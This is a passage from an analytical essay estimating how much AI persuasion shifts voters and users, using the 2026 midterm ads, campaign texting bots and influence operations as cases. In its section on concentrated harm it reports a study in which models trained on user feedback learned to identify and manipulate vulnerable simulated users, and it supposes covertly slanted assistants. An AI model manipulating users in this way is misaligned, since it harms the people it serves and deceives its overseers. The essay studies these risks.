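a / (1 − k).

With a weekly push of 0.1 points, the total shift levels off at 0.2 points if half survives each week and at 1 point if 90% survives. If everything survives, it reaches 5.2 points after a year and keeps growing. Baseball is an unusually favorable example because a hit stays on the scoreboard, so the surviving fraction, k, is 1. An opinion shift that fades to 40% of its original size in a month keeps roughly 80% each week, so the total never exceeds about five times the weekly push.

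Anvari's group has the better argument, because k differs greatly between behaviors. Allcott and Todd Rogers found that households saved energy after each of the first letters and then slid back, but the cycles weakened over time. When the letters stopped after two years, the savings shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. Those savings last, whereas the effect of reranked social media feeds seems to level off early. Adding up effects across people is safer than adding them up over time, provided that someone has measured the final behavior, as the Facebook researchers did with votes.

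### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, identified at least 164 such ads by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Spending had reached $137 million by mid-October (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026). The final figure was $187 million (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). That is more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, which was therefore about $60,000 at most. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

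Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, cites a report that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer about how they were made.

Before the vote, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that strategists and experts thought the ads appeared to be effective. Afterwards few people thought so. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. (A deepfake is an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice.)

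Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion from the polls, that AI ads did not change many minds late in the campaign. If they had, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

That is decent evidence against a very large late effect in the Republicans' favor, but weak evidence about anything smaller. Campaigns had spent $80 million by early September, and the polls would already reflect any change of mind those ads caused. Polls can also be wrong for unrelated reasons, such as a wrong guess about who will turn out. And losing an election does not show that the loser's ads failed, since the party might have lost by more without them.

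The ads also differ from subtle optimization because viewers know that a campaign ad is meant to win their vote. The reports describe AI as a tool for producing videos and give no sign that anyone tested thousands of versions on voters, so the midterms provide more evidence about cheap advertising than about optimized advertising.

### Chatbots that text voters

Text messages are closer to the experiments in which AI persuaded people so well, because the voter can reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes bots that campaigns load with approved material. The bots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

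Few voters reply to political chatbots. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Taylor won by such a wide margin that the chatbot can hardly have decided the result.

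Tadepalli describes a campaign with a 1.7% reply rate, in which only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that its reply rate was higher, at 5% to 10%. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. These statements could both be true if voters received several messages each, or if the firm doesn't count a one-word reply as a conversation.

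Such low response rates cancel most of the advantage of conversation. If everyone who replied had been as persuadable as the participants in Kalla's open conversation, who shifted by 21 points, then at a reply rate of 1.7% the average shift among everyone texted would be

0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 points.

If only the people who stayed for an hour changed their minds, the total would be 0.04 to 0.07 points. People who answer campaign texts may also have firmer opinions than people who join a study, which would lower it further.

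### Influence operations with few readers

Foreign propagandists have less to lose from dishonesty than a campaign does, but they too have struggled to find an audience. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In the first report, OpenAI graded five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2. Many operations got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

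He also gives a commercial example, in which an advocacy group, the Midas Project, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, though nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

These cases have two weaknesses as a guide to upper bounds. The five scores are from 2024, and operators have had much better models since. More importantly, investigators can grade only the operations they discover. A clumsy network of fake accounts is easier to find than one that passes for ordinary users, so the known cases probably understate what the most skillful operations achieve.

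### How far attention limits influence

Simon and Tadepalli both attribute the missing real-world effects to a shortage of attention, and campaign costs support that explanation. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The text itself costs almost nothing, so most of the money must go to getting people to read it. With the same budget, a campaign using a language model could persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters. That is far short of superpersuasion, though it could decide a close race.

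Attention is only part of the explanation. Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments probably hold their beliefs loosely and trust the AI by default, whereas people start out suspicious of online strangers and campaign texts.

Both points are convincing for ads, texts and fake accounts, but much less so for an assistant, search engine or feed that people already use and trust. Tadepalli excludes this case, and mentions that an AI in control of a platform could manipulate its recommendations. Subtle optimization is most likely to happen in these trusted services. Kalla's covert effect of 1 point is small, but it is nearly three times the 0.36 points from the texting calculation.

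### Effects too small for polls

The absence of visible effects also means less than it seems to, because nobody could see an effect of the size in the election example. A margin shift of 0.6 points changes one candidate's share by 0.3 points. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, detecting a change from 50% to 50.3% takes

n ≈ 16 × 0.25 / 0.003² ≈ 440,000

people in each of two polls. Ordinary polls ask about a thousand. Even a poll of 440,000 would not settle the matter, since an error of one point in its assumptions about who votes would be more than three times the effect.

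Turnout in congressional elections rose from 37.2% of the voting-age population in 2006 to 37.8% in 2010. Facebook's reminder to vote contributed an estimated 0.14 points, less than a quarter of that ordinary rise, and no one could have detected its effect from the totals alone. Researchers detected it because Facebook withheld the reminder from a random group and they checked the voting records.

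An outsider who suspects a slanted assistant has no such group to compare. The company could create one, but it would have no reason to publish the results if it wanted to hide the slant. Observed elections can therefore help rule out shifts of many points, such as a hypnotic persuader would cause, but are almost no help in ruling out a shift of a few tenths of a point.

### Harm concentrated in a few people

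The election example spreads a small change evenly over many voters, but the same average can come from a large effect on very few. Optimization can make effects more uneven if the software learns whom to target. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. When only 2% of those users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Real people may respond differently, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to identify vulnerable users without being told to.

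Even a small effect can do serious harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This does not mean that the chatbot caused their condition. But if a more agreeable tone raised the rate of such crises from 0.07% to 0.08%, it would affect 10,000 more people among 100 million users. The standardized effect would still be only about 0.004, a tenth of the average for government nudges.

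A test would need about 1.1 million users per version to detect that increase reliably. A large company has enough users, but it would find the harm only if it counted severe cases directly. Average satisfaction could rise in the same test, because most people might like the new tone.
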